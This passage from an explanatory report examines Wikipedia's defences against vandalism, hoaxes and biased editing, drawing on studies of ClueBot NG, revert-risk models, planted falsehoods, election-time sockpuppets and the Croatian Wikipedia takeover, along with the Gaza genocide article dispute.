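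That is too weak a reason to revert an edit, since "stinks" might belong in an article about cheese. ClueBot NG therefore passes the word scores and the other numbers to a small neural network. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers until it produces one score between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the weights until vandal edits tended to score high and good edits low.

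The operators set the score threshold by experiment, because a score of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that nine out of ten such edits are vandalism, though people often read it that way. They choose how many mistakes they will accept, run the network on labelled edits that weren't used to train it, and find the score that gives this result. Extra rules further limit what the bot reverts. For instance, it leaves alone edits by people with a long record and normally doesn't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day. A vandal can therefore get past it by repeating the edit, which people then have to deal with.

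### Choosing the threshold

ClueBot NG's documentation reports that the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at a false positive rate of 0.1% (wrong reverts as a share of good edits), and about 55% at 0.25%. Take 100,000 edits, of which 5,000 are vandalism:

| | 0.1% false positives | 0.25% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Vandal edits reverted | 2,000 | 2,750 |
| Vandal edits left for people | 3,000 | 2,250 |
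| Good edits reverted | 95 | about 238 |
| Share of reverts that are correct | 95% | 92% |

At the stricter setting, the bot removes 21 vandal edits for each good edit it removes. Loosening the threshold removes another 750 vandal edits and another 143 good ones, a ratio of only about five to one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong revert does. If the bot misses vandalism, a patroller can still catch it a few minutes later, but a newcomer whose honest work is reverted may not come back. Halfaker et al. identified strict reverting and automated tools as key reasons Wikipedia was keeping fewer of its newcomers.

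The result also depends on how common vandalism is. If only 1% of the 100,000 edits were vandalism, the stricter setting would revert 400 bad edits and 99 good ones, so about one revert in five would be a mistake. A threshold that works on one language edition may therefore do badly on another.

In early 2026, the Foundation compared volunteers' bots with its own software. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* gives results for one week in January on the Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in easy English. Other people later undid 6.2% of the local bot's reverts. This figure, which the Foundation calls a false positive rate, is a share of the bot's reverts. It can't be compared with ClueBot NG's 0.1%, which is a share of all good edits. In the example above, a rate of 0.1% means that about 5% of reverts are wrong.

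The sample was also tiny: the other percentages imply that the bot made about 32 reverts that week, so the 6.2% that were undone amount to two edits. Two mistakes among roughly 4,000 good edits would be a rate of 0.05%. But people and bots together reverted 509 edits that week, so the cautious bot left nearly all the work to others. On the Romanian Wikipedia, the share of reverts that were undone was 1.7%. Neither percentage counts wrong reverts that nobody undid.

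### Revert-risk models and Automoderator

Wikimedia Phabricator lists only nine Wikipedias with volunteer-made anti-vandalism bots, and some of those bots have stopped. The Bulgarian one had not run since August 2025, and the Portuguese one appeared to have been idle since 2020. Lo and Walton (2024) explain in *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* that each bot needs a volunteer with the skills to build and maintain it, so an edition can lose a vital service when that person leaves.

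The Foundation has responded with *revert-risk models*, which estimate the chance that someone will revert an edit. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, describe one that covers 47 languages. They started with about 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022. Language models scored the text that each edit added, removed or changed, along with the page's title. A final program combined these scores with facts about the edit and its author, using 137 inputs in all.

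Unlike ClueBot NG, this model learned from reverts instead of vandalism labels. The reverts were already in the edit histories, which made it possible to cover so many languages, but editors also revert honest mistakes and changes they merely dislike. The researchers removed *edit wars*, in which people keep undoing one another, because an edit that repairs damage can be reverted too and so look like a bad one. The model still learns what editors tend to reject, including any unfairness in their habits.

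They tested it on about a million edits from the following week. The model ranked a reverted edit as riskier than one that survived 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES, the Foundation's older system, and 75% for a crude rule that treats every unregistered editor as a vandal. When the model was set to find three-quarters of the reverted edits, 28% of its flags were correct, compared with 22% for ORES.

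That crude rule does well because editors revert unregistered editors more often, 7.9 times as often as registered ones in these data. ORES flagged unregistered editors 20 times as often as registered ones, and the new model flagged them 9.5 times as often. A version that used no information about who made the edit lowered the ratio to 3.1, but its ranking accuracy fell to 84%. So the Foundation could treat unregistered editors more evenly, but it would miss more bad edits or flag more good ones.

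People can use such scores in two ways. A patroller's list can tolerate many false alarms, because someone looks before anything happens. In 2025 the Foundation calculated thresholds that would flag about 15% of the edits nobody had reverted, using roughly a year of edits from each of more than 25 editions. The raw counts in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* give very different results by language:

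| Language edition | Threshold | Edits that people reverted | Share of these flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.56 | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 4.5% | 97% | 23% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |

A patroller on the German Wikipedia would find one edit that deserved reverting among every five or six flagged, while a patroller on the Urdu Wikipedia would find one in a hundred. The Urdu edition may have little vandalism, or too few people to revert it. These counts can't show which, because any edit that wasn't reverted counts as good.

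*Automoderator* uses revert-risk scores to revert edits automatically. The Foundation builds and runs it, but each language edition must request it, and local administrators set the threshold and can switch it off. Before deployment, editors could use a test spreadsheet to compare their decisions with the software's. Lo and Walton report that it was running on five Wikipedias in late 2024, using a simpler model that does not analyze the text's language. Automoderator has since replaced the volunteer bot on the Spanish Wikipedia.

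A threshold taken from one Wikipedia can fit another badly. In the Simple English test, the Foundation tried the multilingual model at 0.87, a setting that had suggested a 1% error rate on the Indonesian Wikipedia. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 edits in the week, over 70 more than people and bots actually reverted. A Foundation employee concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for Simple English.

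### What happened when ClueBot NG stopped

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages to compare how quickly editors undid bad edits with and without the bot. The time to revert almost doubled while the bot was down. People undid fewer of the bad edits at first, but eventually undid the rest.

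The bot therefore made repair faster, and when it was down, patrollers could still do its work, though more slowly. The study can't measure how much damage everyone missed, because it counts an edit as bad only if somebody reverted it. The outages also happened 15 years ago, and a longer one today might go differently if fewer patrollers were available.

Quick repair matters more when other services copy Wikipedia automatically. In 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's entry in Wikidata, and iPhones began to answer questions about the Bulgarian national anthem with "Despacito", a pop song. In August 2026 somebody edited Wikipedia to say that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had died, and Google's information panel repeated it. The blogger onyxdigital, in *The correction runs on a different clock*, points out that Wikipedia's edit history records when the false statement appeared and when it was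 removed, while Google publishes no such record for its panel, so people who rely on the panel can't check how long it was wrong. A copy of Wikipedia saved on a particular date can also preserve damage that editors have since repaired.

### False claims planted as a test

Studies of reverts count only the damage that someone found, whereas researchers who plant errors themselves know exactly how many there are. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an early trial in which Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted small falsehoods, such as a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. Volunteers removed every one within three hours.

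But an editor who finds one bad edit often checks everything else that person has done, so one lucky discovery can lead to the removal of a whole set of errors. The philosopher Magnus (2008), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, tried to reduce this effect when he planted invented claims in articles about philosophers in late 2007. He tracked each claim for 48 hours. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of the claims, with a median response time of two and a quarter hours.

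That median covers only the claims that someone noticed. The raw data Magnus put online for *Fibs in the Wikipedia* list 36 claims. Editors reverted 15 and marked three as doubtful or lacking a source, and the other 18 were untouched after two days. Six of the 15 reverts came from two editors who each found one false claim and then removed two more from the same source, so four of those removals followed from other discoveries.

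Outrageous claims weren't always removed first. A story that Hegel had run naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer stayed up for nearly eight hours before an editor removed it. Nobody removed the claim that J. M. E. McTaggart's antiques included the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose. A false claim about David Hume wrestling with local sportsmen went unchallenged for 52 hours, until a vandal drew attention to it by filling part of the article with obscene nonsense. An editor undid the nonsense immediately, and two minutes later marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation.

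Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and got "surprisingly similar results", although the English Wikipedia by then had ClueBot NG and better tools for patrollers. If the similarity is real, those tools did little to speed up the removal of subtle falsehoods. That would fit how they work, since they look for signs of bad editing and don't check facts. But Magnus calls the method crude, and a test with such small samples could easily miss a moderate improvement.

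### How long hoaxes survive

Whole articles about things that don't exist are easier to count than single false sentences, because editors mark the entire page. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) collected 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Trusted editors review each new article and either accept it or mark it as suspicious. They reach 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day.

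Of the hoaxes eventually discovered, editors flagged 90% within an hour of that review, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had an even chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Most hoaxes attracted few readers, with a median of three views a day among those that lasted at least a week, but 24 of them had more than 10,000 views each.

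These numbers make the defences look better than they are, because the collection doesn't include hoaxes that nobody has discovered. The study also leaves out false sentences in otherwise genuine articles, which Wikipedia has no standard way to label.

The first review is a strong filter, but reviewers partly judge by appearance. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust well-formatted pages. A program reached 86% on the same pairs by also using the creator's history and the way other articles mentioned the subject. Other articles usually mention a real subject before it gets its own page, but they seldom mention a hoax. When they do, somebody has often added the mention shortly before creating the hoax page.

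Kumar and colleagues found that a program that saw only the article's appearance did no better than chance. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which studied a separate collection of 311 hoaxes, likewise found that they closely resemble genuine articles in style and structure. A person working alone can imitate an encyclopedia's prose, but inventing a place for the subject in the rest of the encyclopedia takes more effort. Current revert-risk models offer little help with new hoax articles. Trokhymovych and colleagues excluded edits that create a page, as did the Foundation in its Simple English test.

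### Jar'Edo Wens

On May 29, 2005, an unregistered user in Australia created a two-sentence article about Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Aboriginal god of earthly knowledge and physical might. The name is probably "Jared Owens" with the spacing and punctuation changed. The article cited no sources. It stayed on the English Wikipedia for nine years, nine months and three days, longer than any other hoax known there at the time.

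The author was active for eleven minutes and made one other edit, adding a god called "Yohrmum" to a list of Australian deities. Editors removed that edit much sooner than the article. If they had checked the author's other contribution, as the editors in Magnus's experiment did, they would have found the article.

Later defences didn't help because they applied to new articles and edits, and this page already existed. The English Wikipedia stopped letting unregistered people create articles in December 2005, review of new articles began in November 2007, and ClueBot NG started in 2010. An editor tagged the page in August 2009 for problems including its lack of sources, but nobody marked it as a possible hoax until November 2014. An administrator deleted it in March 2015.

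Meanwhile, volunteers translated the hoax for the French, Polish, Russian and Turkish Wikipedias, and the name entered Wikidata. A book on atheism listed Jar'Edo Wens among forgotten gods, and a science fiction author borrowed the name for a character. Anyone who checked the claim by counting its mentions would have become more confident in it over time.

The hoax was simple. Anyone could have ended it after May 2005 by looking for a reliable source and removing the article when they found none. But the sentences contained no insults or odd formatting, and few people who read them knew enough to object. More elaborate hoaxes can also get past closer scrutiny. An article on the invented "Bicholim conflict" held "good article" status, which requires a volunteer's review, for about five years before an editor exposed it in 2012.

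### What damage costs and what repair costs

A common explanation for Wikipedia's survival is that undoing damage takes less effort than doing it. A vandal has to think of something and type it, while an editor can restore the previous version with a click. Vandals may also lose interest when their work disappears in seconds. The explanation is plausible for obscenities and blanked pages, and it is consistent with how quickly most hoaxes are removed, but none of these studies measured how much time vandals and editors spent.

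The click is also the smallest part of the work. An editor has to find the bad edit among good ones and decide that it is bad. If *c* is the time to judge one flagged edit, *p* the share of flags that are correct and *u* the time to undo an edit, then each bad edit costs

*c* ÷ *p* + *u*

in people's time. Suppose a patroller recognizes crude vandalism in five seconds and needs another five to undo it. With the German list, where 18% of flags are correct, each removal costs 5 ÷ 0.18 + 5, or about 33 seconds. The vandal may have spent about as long. Patrollers can improve on this by starting with the highest scores, where more flags are correct, and a bot that handles the most obvious cases costs them almost nothing. Automatic detection does as much to make repair cheap as the undo button.

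Now suppose the edit is a fluent paragraph with footnotes, and checking it means spending ten minutes finding and reading a source. At the same 18%, each removal takes about 56 minutes, while a person with a chatbot can produce the paragraph in one. The 56 minutes may be too low, because software that looks for clumsy or abusive editing will rank good prose as safe, which would probably lower *p*. At Wiki Education, staff spent far longer cleaning up flagged articles than the students had probably spent on them, which is evidence that the time advantage can shift from reviewers to the people adding bad text.

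Deterrence is weaker too. Warnings and blocks deter people who know they are doing damage, or at least remove them. Someone who pastes in chatbot text to be helpful may stop after an explanation, but the next person will need the same explanation. Someone who wants to deceive no longer has to write well, because a model can write the long, orderly article that once took a hoaxer an evening. It can also draft mentions of the hoax for other articles, but the hoaxer would still need accounts with a believable history to add them, and each extra edit is another chance for somebody to notice.

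Editors can spend less time checking by making the author do more of the work, as Wiki Education does when it asks for the source paragraph behind each flagged claim. If a quotation cuts the check from ten minutes to one, the time per removal falls from 56 minutes to under six. Software that compares claims with sources could reduce it further where it can open the source, and AI detectors can raise *p* by selecting riskier text. Six minutes is still longer than it takes to generate the paragraph, so editors would also need to remove text whose author doesn't reply, without first proving it false, even though some of it would be true.

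## Self-government: how editors settle disputes, and how a group can take over

A rule that lets editors remove text before anyone has proved it false gives a lot of power to whoever applies it. On Wikipedia, volunteers write such rules, apply them and hear complaints about one another. No editor-in-chief has the last word on an article. Editors seek *consensus* by weighing arguments in open discussion, not only by counting votes.

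### From the talk page to the Arbitration Committee

Two editors might disagree about Ida Korsund, the invented chemist. Each has a source, but one writes that she devised a new way of refining fish oil and the other credits her supervisor. They can revert each other, but on the English Wikipedia anyone who makes more than three reverts to a page within 24 hours risks a block. So they move to the article's talk page and compare sources. If they still disagree, they can ask an outsider for an opinion or post on a noticeboard for questions about sources or neutrality.

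If that doesn't help, either of them can open a *request for comment*, a short, neutral question on the talk page that the software advertises to editors elsewhere on the site, usually for 30 days. An experienced editor who took no part then reads the discussion and closes it by writing down the outcome. The closer gives little weight to arguments that aren't based on the sources or that contradict policy, so three people who cite two good histories of the industry can prevail over eight who feel that Korsund deserved the credit. Closers are not supposed to add their own views on the dispute. If there is no consensus, the earlier wording usually stays. Anyone who thinks the closer misread the discussion can ask other editors to review the decision.

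Many disputes end with wording both sides can accept. In July 2022, editors fought over how the article "Recession" should define the term, and right-wing commentators accused them of following the Biden administration's interpretation. According to *List of edit wars on Wikipedia*, administrators protected the page from new users, and within about two weeks editors agreed to explain that scholars and the public use the word in several ways.

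Sanctions deal with people's behaviour. Administrators can block an account, and editors can agree to ban someone from a topic or from the whole site. On subjects with a history of bitter disputes, a single administrator can impose a topic ban or limit an editor to one revert a day. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of up to 15 volunteers elected by the English Wikipedia's editors. It hears evidence about conduct and can ban editors or remove administrators, but it does not rule on what an article should say.

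In January 2025 the committee barred several editors from articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but their existing text stayed unless somebody changed it. *Damage Done*, published in October 2026 by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, says that nobody has reviewed the banned editors' work and that bias remains. The ADL is a party to these disputes, and in 2024 editors rated it generally unreliable on this conflict. But its complaint identifies a gap in the procedure, because a ban doesn't trigger a review of the editor's earlier work.

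### What the Wikimedia Foundation decides

The Foundation sets terms of use for everyone who edits. It can remove material when a law or court requires it, and it can ban people from all its sites, for example to protect other users. By long custom, it does not decide what articles say.

Editors have resisted when the Foundation went further. In 2019 it banned Fram, an English Wikipedia administrator, for a year. Other administrators resigned in protest, and the Foundation let the Arbitration Committee review the case. The committee lifted the ban but did not restore Fram's administrator powers.

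*Policies and risk mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* (2025) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act treats Wikipedia as a "very large online platform", a category with extra duties to reduce risks such as election disinformation. The law fits Wikipedia's self-government awkwardly, because those duties fall on the Foundation while volunteers do nearly all the moderation.

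### Can open argument produce reliable text?

This system should work when enough editors watch an article, they hold differing views, the record of their changes is public, and they can enforce shared rules about sources. Someone willing and able to correct a false or slanted sentence should then find it sooner or later.

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) summarizes research suggesting that articles tend to become more moderate in tone as they receive more edits. People who disagree with a slanted article come to edit it, its most partisan writers tend to leave, and those who stay tone down their own writing. But many articles get little of this attention. Britta Gustafson has edited since Wikipedia's first year and defends its rules in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), but she concedes there that second-tier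 articles don't consistently get it. A moderate tone also doesn't make an article accurate, because a compromise between a true account and a false one is partly false.

Disagreement seems to improve articles too. Shi and colleagues found that politically mixed teams write better articles on politics, social issues and science than teams with one outlook, probably because mixed teams argue longer on talk pages. Editors from opposing parties do work on the same articles. *Jointly They Edit* (2013) found that self-declared Democrats and Republicans had 44 of their 100 most-edited articles in common.

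The mix of editors is narrow in other ways, however. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) examined the most active editors of 80 English articles, half on controversial subjects, and recorded 800 pairings of an editor with an article. In 14.2% of these, the editor publicly identified as female. Of the pairings with location data, 67.9% involved editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. These figures are rough because many editors state neither their sex nor their country. The paper also found that small groups sometimes dominated the discussion of controversial articles. An editor who leaves such a discussion may have lost the argument or may just have had less free time than the others.

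Public records let anyone check which account changed a sentence and the reason given, but not who runs the account. One person can pose as several people by running several accounts, which editors call *sockpuppets*. A few trusted volunteers called checkusers can look for sockpuppets in technical data such as internet addresses. Neither the public nor checkusers can see what editors arrange in private chats.

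Enforcing the rules can also create a slant. For *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information* (2015), researchers added positive and negative facts, with citations, to the pages of US senators. Editors removed negative facts more often and faster than positive ones on the pages of sitting senators, but not on those of retired or dead senators. This gave readers a more favorable picture of sitting senators than the sources did. The researchers suggest that editors may apply the strict rules on living people more cautiously to sitting senators, or may be overcorrecting for the abuse their pages attract.

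Even when all four conditions hold, open argument can only produce text that matches the sources editors accept. If those sources share a mistake, editors are unlikely to find it by arguing longer.

### Politicians' pages at election time

Elections are a useful test because many people want to change the same pages at once. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied edits to US politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential election cycle. They scored edits for revert risk, searched for dates when editing patterns shifted abruptly, and labelled more than 1,700 edits by hand.

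Both the number of edits and their predicted risk of being reverted rose sharply at major political moments. Republicans' pages, especially Donald Trump's, received many more edits than Democrats' pages, and those edits had higher risk scores. This doesn't show how fairly editors treated the two parties, because the scores reflect editors' habits as well as the quality of the edits.

Editors quickly reverted high-risk edits, but problematic edits with lower risk scores could stay up for long periods. Only about 1% of the labelled edits, roughly 17, were overt misinformation, and these more often involved biased wording than wrong facts. With so few cases, the balance between the two is uncertain, but more biased wording is what one would expect if the defences mostly catch crude damage. Formisano and colleagues conclude that subtle manipulation is the greater challenge.

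In *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*, Mantzarlis (2026) identified nine accounts that targeted five closely fought districts in the 2026 midterm elections. On September 21, one of them rewrote the "Political positions" section of the article on Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate in Arizona, and deleted text that called him a "moderate Democrat". An edit like this contains no obscenity and may not change any dates or numbers. Mantzarlis used the public edit history to reconstruct what the accounts had done, but the findings were not published until November 25, three weeks after the vote.

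Other edits favoured a Democrat. IBTimes UK's *Abdul El-Sayed's Wikipedia Page Lost References to Controversies Before Senate Win* (2026) describes an account that removed or softened mentions of controversies about El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan. The edits don't prove that anyone in politics organised them, because a campaign worker and an enthusiastic supporter can leave identical edit histories.

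### Critics who allege bias

The longest-running complaint is that Wikipedia leans left. Larry Sanger, who founded it with Jimmy Wales, points to the list on which editors rate sources, saying in Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) that very few left-wing outlets are heavily restricted. Editors treat some left-wing outlets with caution, including Daily Kos and CounterPunch, but Reason agrees with Sanger that they mark far more right-wing outlets as questionable. Wales replies that the right has more low-quality outlets. Sanger thinks editors know this isn't the real reason for the difference.

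The count fits both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure the accuracy of left-wing and right-wing outlets without knowing how editors had rated them, then check whether editors rate right-wing outlets more harshly than equally accurate left-wing ones. Neither Sanger nor Wales offers such a test.

Other critics point to who writes the articles. The Washington Examiner's *Musk calls Wikipedia ‘broken’ after page resurfaces defining Trump as ‘fascist’* reports that two editors made 91.2% of the edits to a 2024 article called "Donald Trump and fascism". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a couple of people often write most of a new article. The page also did not stay as its authors had left it, since its title later changed to the more modest "Comparisons between Donald Trump and fascism". *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* advises researchers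 who study bias not to treat an editor's point of view as a breach of neutrality, and to distinguish edits that lasted seconds from those that many readers saw.

Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses* sets out Sanger's proposals for a different system, which include allowing citations to blacklisted sources, with a note on how different groups regard them. Articles would not take sides on divisive topics, even where one side dominates academia or the mainstream media. Readers would see more dissenting views and could judge for themselves. But an article on vaccines might then have to present as an open question something that medical research treats as settled. It would also be less useful for checking an AI model, because it would mostly record who believes what.

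In June 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger after he drafted a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" and tried to recruit his followers to help change the rules. Gustafson argues that the draft was not an offence but the recruiting broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. Such rules exist because a request for comment is of little use if one side can bring in a crowd of supporters. They also make change harder for people whose allies are mostly outside Wikipedia, and Sanger complains that few people inside it share his views.

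Some critics have given up on reforming Wikipedia and now build rivals to it. DiResta argues in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that they do this because Wikipedia has no editorial team that an owner could fire. The best-known rival is Elon Musk's Grokipedia. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament tend to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones than Wikipedia's. This is evidence that replacing the editors has not improved the sourcing, though it doesn't prove that Wikipedia is neutral.

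### The dispute over "Gaza genocide"

Editors can agree about most of the facts and still disagree about what neutrality requires. *Grappling with polarization on Wikipedia* (2024), a study of the article on former Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos, concluded that it isn't enough to "just present the facts" in a polarised dispute. It recommends training editors who know the literature well enough to find common ground between the positions.

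The English Wikipedia's article on genocide in Gaza has been a harder case. An editor created it in December 2023. In July 2024, after a long discussion, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide", dropping the earlier title's reference to allegations. By autumn 2025, the opening sentence stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was intentionally and systematically destroying the Palestinian people in Gaza.

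*A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) recounts that Wales called the article "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a long time" in a CNN interview in November 2025. The day before the interview, Wales had posted a statement on the talk page suggesting that the article instead say that several governments, organisations and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Some news reports said that Wales had locked the article, but Gizmodo reported that it was already locked because of the dispute.

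Editors rebuffed Wales, and many were angry because they had already spent a lot of time weighing the evidence. One told him to "show your homework and argue your position", and noted, correctly, that he was just an editor. Wales once had special powers, but The Signpost records that he gave up the power to ban editors in 2022 and lost automatic administrator rights in 2023.

Wales's argument did have a basis in Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which tells editors not to state seriously contested claims as fact. Israel National News quotes him as saying that neutrality is "non-negotiable", so a consensus of editors cannot override it, and the policy does say this. But Wikipedia's editors also decide by consensus whether a particular sentence is neutral.

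The two sides also gave weight to different sources. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars both concluded that Israel was committing genocide. Israel and the United States rejected this conclusion, and the International Court of Justice had not ruled when Wales wrote. Someone who relies mostly on genocide scholars can regard the question as largely settled, while someone who gives weight to governments and the lack of a court ruling will call it contested. The policy generally favours academic sources, but does not specify how much disagreement among governments makes a claim "seriously contested".

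In November 2026 the article still opened with the statement in Wikipedia's own voice. Wales's failure is good evidence that a famous founder can't dictate an article's content, but it doesn't show that the editors chose the right wording.

Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) connects the dispute to AI chatbots, which get much of their information from Wikipedia. The article's wording also affects tests that check a model's claims against Wikipedia. A checker that uses the current article will mark "Israel is committing genocide in Gaza" as supported. With Wales's wording, it should accept only a statement about who has said so. An edit to the article can therefore change the label even when events in Gaza haven't changed. Anyone who scores models against Wikipedia should leave such claims out or test only whether the model attributes them correctly.

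### What capture is

*Capture* is a group's lasting control of a reference work's rules and content for its own ends. It differs from vandalism, bias and outside pressure. An insult in Korsund's biography is vandalism, and any editor can undo it. If most of the article's editors come from her home town and exaggerate her achievements, the article is biased, but a newcomer with a good source can still challenge it. A fishing company that threatens to sue an editor over a paragraph on pollution is applying outside pressure.

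It becomes capture when Korsund's admirers hold the administrator posts, block anyone who cites her critics, and choose the next administrators. The newcomer with the good source can no longer win the dispute and has nobody to appeal to within that edition. Writers on politics make a similar distinction between bribing an official to apply a law leniently and getting to write the law.

The categories can overlap. Vandals rarely seek control, but a biased group can take over, and a government can encourage it.

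### How a group took over the Croatian Wikipedia

The best-documented takeover is that of the Croatian Wikipedia, which a small group of administrators controlled from at least 2011 to 2020. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs the takeover from 15 interviews with Croatian and Serbian editors and people who work across editions.

The edition began in February 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of them was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a role that can appoint administrators. Another administrator gathered a loyal following, coordinated it in private Discord and Telegram channels, and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. According to one interviewee, a checkuser later fabricated technical data to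 try to clear himself. The group also used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections.

This gave the group control over who could edit, who could become an administrator and who investigated abuse. The group blocked its critics. When one editor pointed out the site's far-right bias, an administrator blocked them under a policy against hate speech. Administrators kept deleting another editor's work on LGBT subjects over points of language or style.

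Croatian Wikipedia's articles changed accordingly. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' much lower death tolls the same weight as historians' estimates. Other articles played down the United Nations tribunal's convictions of Croatians for crimes in the wars of the 1990s, according to *Croatian Wikipedia*, a report for The Signpost (Smallbones, 2021).

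Checking claims against their sources would not reliably have exposed this, because the group also decided which sources were acceptable. A sentence could match its footnote and still rest on a denier's book. Comparing language editions would have revealed the problem, since four large ones differed from the Croatian article on a basic description. But such a comparison can only show where to look, because editions can also differ without a takeover. The Croatian and Bosnian versions described the 1995 Srebrenica massacre as genocide, while an early Serbian version minimised the killings, even though no group had taken over the Serbian edition.

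### Why the safeguards failed, and what ended it

Editors had complained since about 2007, and newspapers had reported on the problem since 2010. The complaints failed locally because the people they were about controlled the response. The edit histories were public, but the real decisions took place in private chats. Opponents left or lost their accounts, which left open argument without the numbers and differing views it needs. As late as June 2021, the page on administrators had no procedure for removing one, and there was no written policy on blocking.

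Outside help was slow because each edition largely governs itself. Editors opened several requests for comment on Meta, the site for discussing matters that affect all Wikimedia projects, but for years these changed nothing. Smallbones reports that the Foundation's later assessment called this an evident failure of the system and noted that no adequate alternative existed.

Volunteers eventually ended the group's control. In November 2020 a request for comment on Meta led to a ban from all Wikimedia projects for Kubura, whom Smallbones names as the group's leader. Editors also removed many of the other administrators. The Foundation was planning its assessment during that discussion, but the outside expert who wrote it didn't start until February 2021, and the Foundation published it that June.

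The expert, an anonymous native speaker, concluded that an organised group with a shared ideology had taken over the edition. The assessment recommended rebuilding local rules with outside help, choosing administrators jointly with the sister editions, and considering merging the edition back into the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia. It warned that banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, who led the Foundation's trust and safety work, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

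An editor told Kharazian and colleagues that people could now write about minority languages in Croatia, which had been "impossible" under the old administrators. Basic rules for administrators were in place by July 2022, but a blocking policy was still under discussion that October. According to Wikipedia's article *Croatian Wikipedia*, the edition had about 230,000 articles and 14 administrators in March 2026. These numbers show that the edition survived, but not how much of the old text remains.

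### Why the Serbian Wikipedia escaped

The assessment put much of the blame on splitting a shared language into national editions. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers understand one another, and the split let editors sort themselves by political outlook. But no group took over the Serbian or Bosnian editions, which came from the same split. The split may have made a takeover possible, but something else must explain why it happened only in the Croatian edition.

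Kharazian and colleagues propose three causes. The first is how attractive an edition was as a target. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian one had little appeal for nationalists. The Croatian and Serbian editions were both attractive targets, so the other two causes concern differences in how they governed themselves: how easily newcomers could gain positions of trust, and whether written rules limited those who held them.

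| | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Reader devices per month | About 4 million | About 4 million |
| Active editors per month | 181 | 318 |
| Early route to administrator | Personal ties to the leading group | One month of editing |
| Removing an administrator | No written procedure by June 2021 | Written procedure with a vote |
| Who may vote | Group used sockpuppets in elections | Accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits |
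| Blocking policy | Still a proposal in October 2022 | Detailed |

Serbian Wikipedia gave administrator rights to anyone who stayed for a month. This brought in so many people with different views that no faction could dominate, and one editor described the split between liberals and right-wingers as about even. The edition then added rules that constrained these administrators. It also had a local association, Wikimedia Serbia, whose public work made a takeover more likely to attract notice. Kharazian and colleagues rate openness without such rules as medium risk.

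This explanation fits the evidence, but comparing one captured edition with three others can't prove it. The Serbian edition also had more speakers to draw on. All the interviews were in English, mostly with people who already saw capture as a threat. Two former Croatian administrators who had reportedly played key roles did not reply. Knowing how things turned out may also have affected interviewees' memories of who was open to newcomers in 2005.

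Editors have reported similar patterns in other language editions. On the Azerbaijani Wikipedia, they described abusive blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in WhatsApp groups, and distorted articles on the Armenian genocide. The case closed in July 2019 after one administrator was removed, but a steward, an elected volunteer with powers across editions, wrote that the deeper problems remained. Kharazian and colleagues also mention reports about the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. Small editions have fewer people to resist a takeover, but the Japanese edition is large, so size alone does not protect an edition.

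### Pressure from governments

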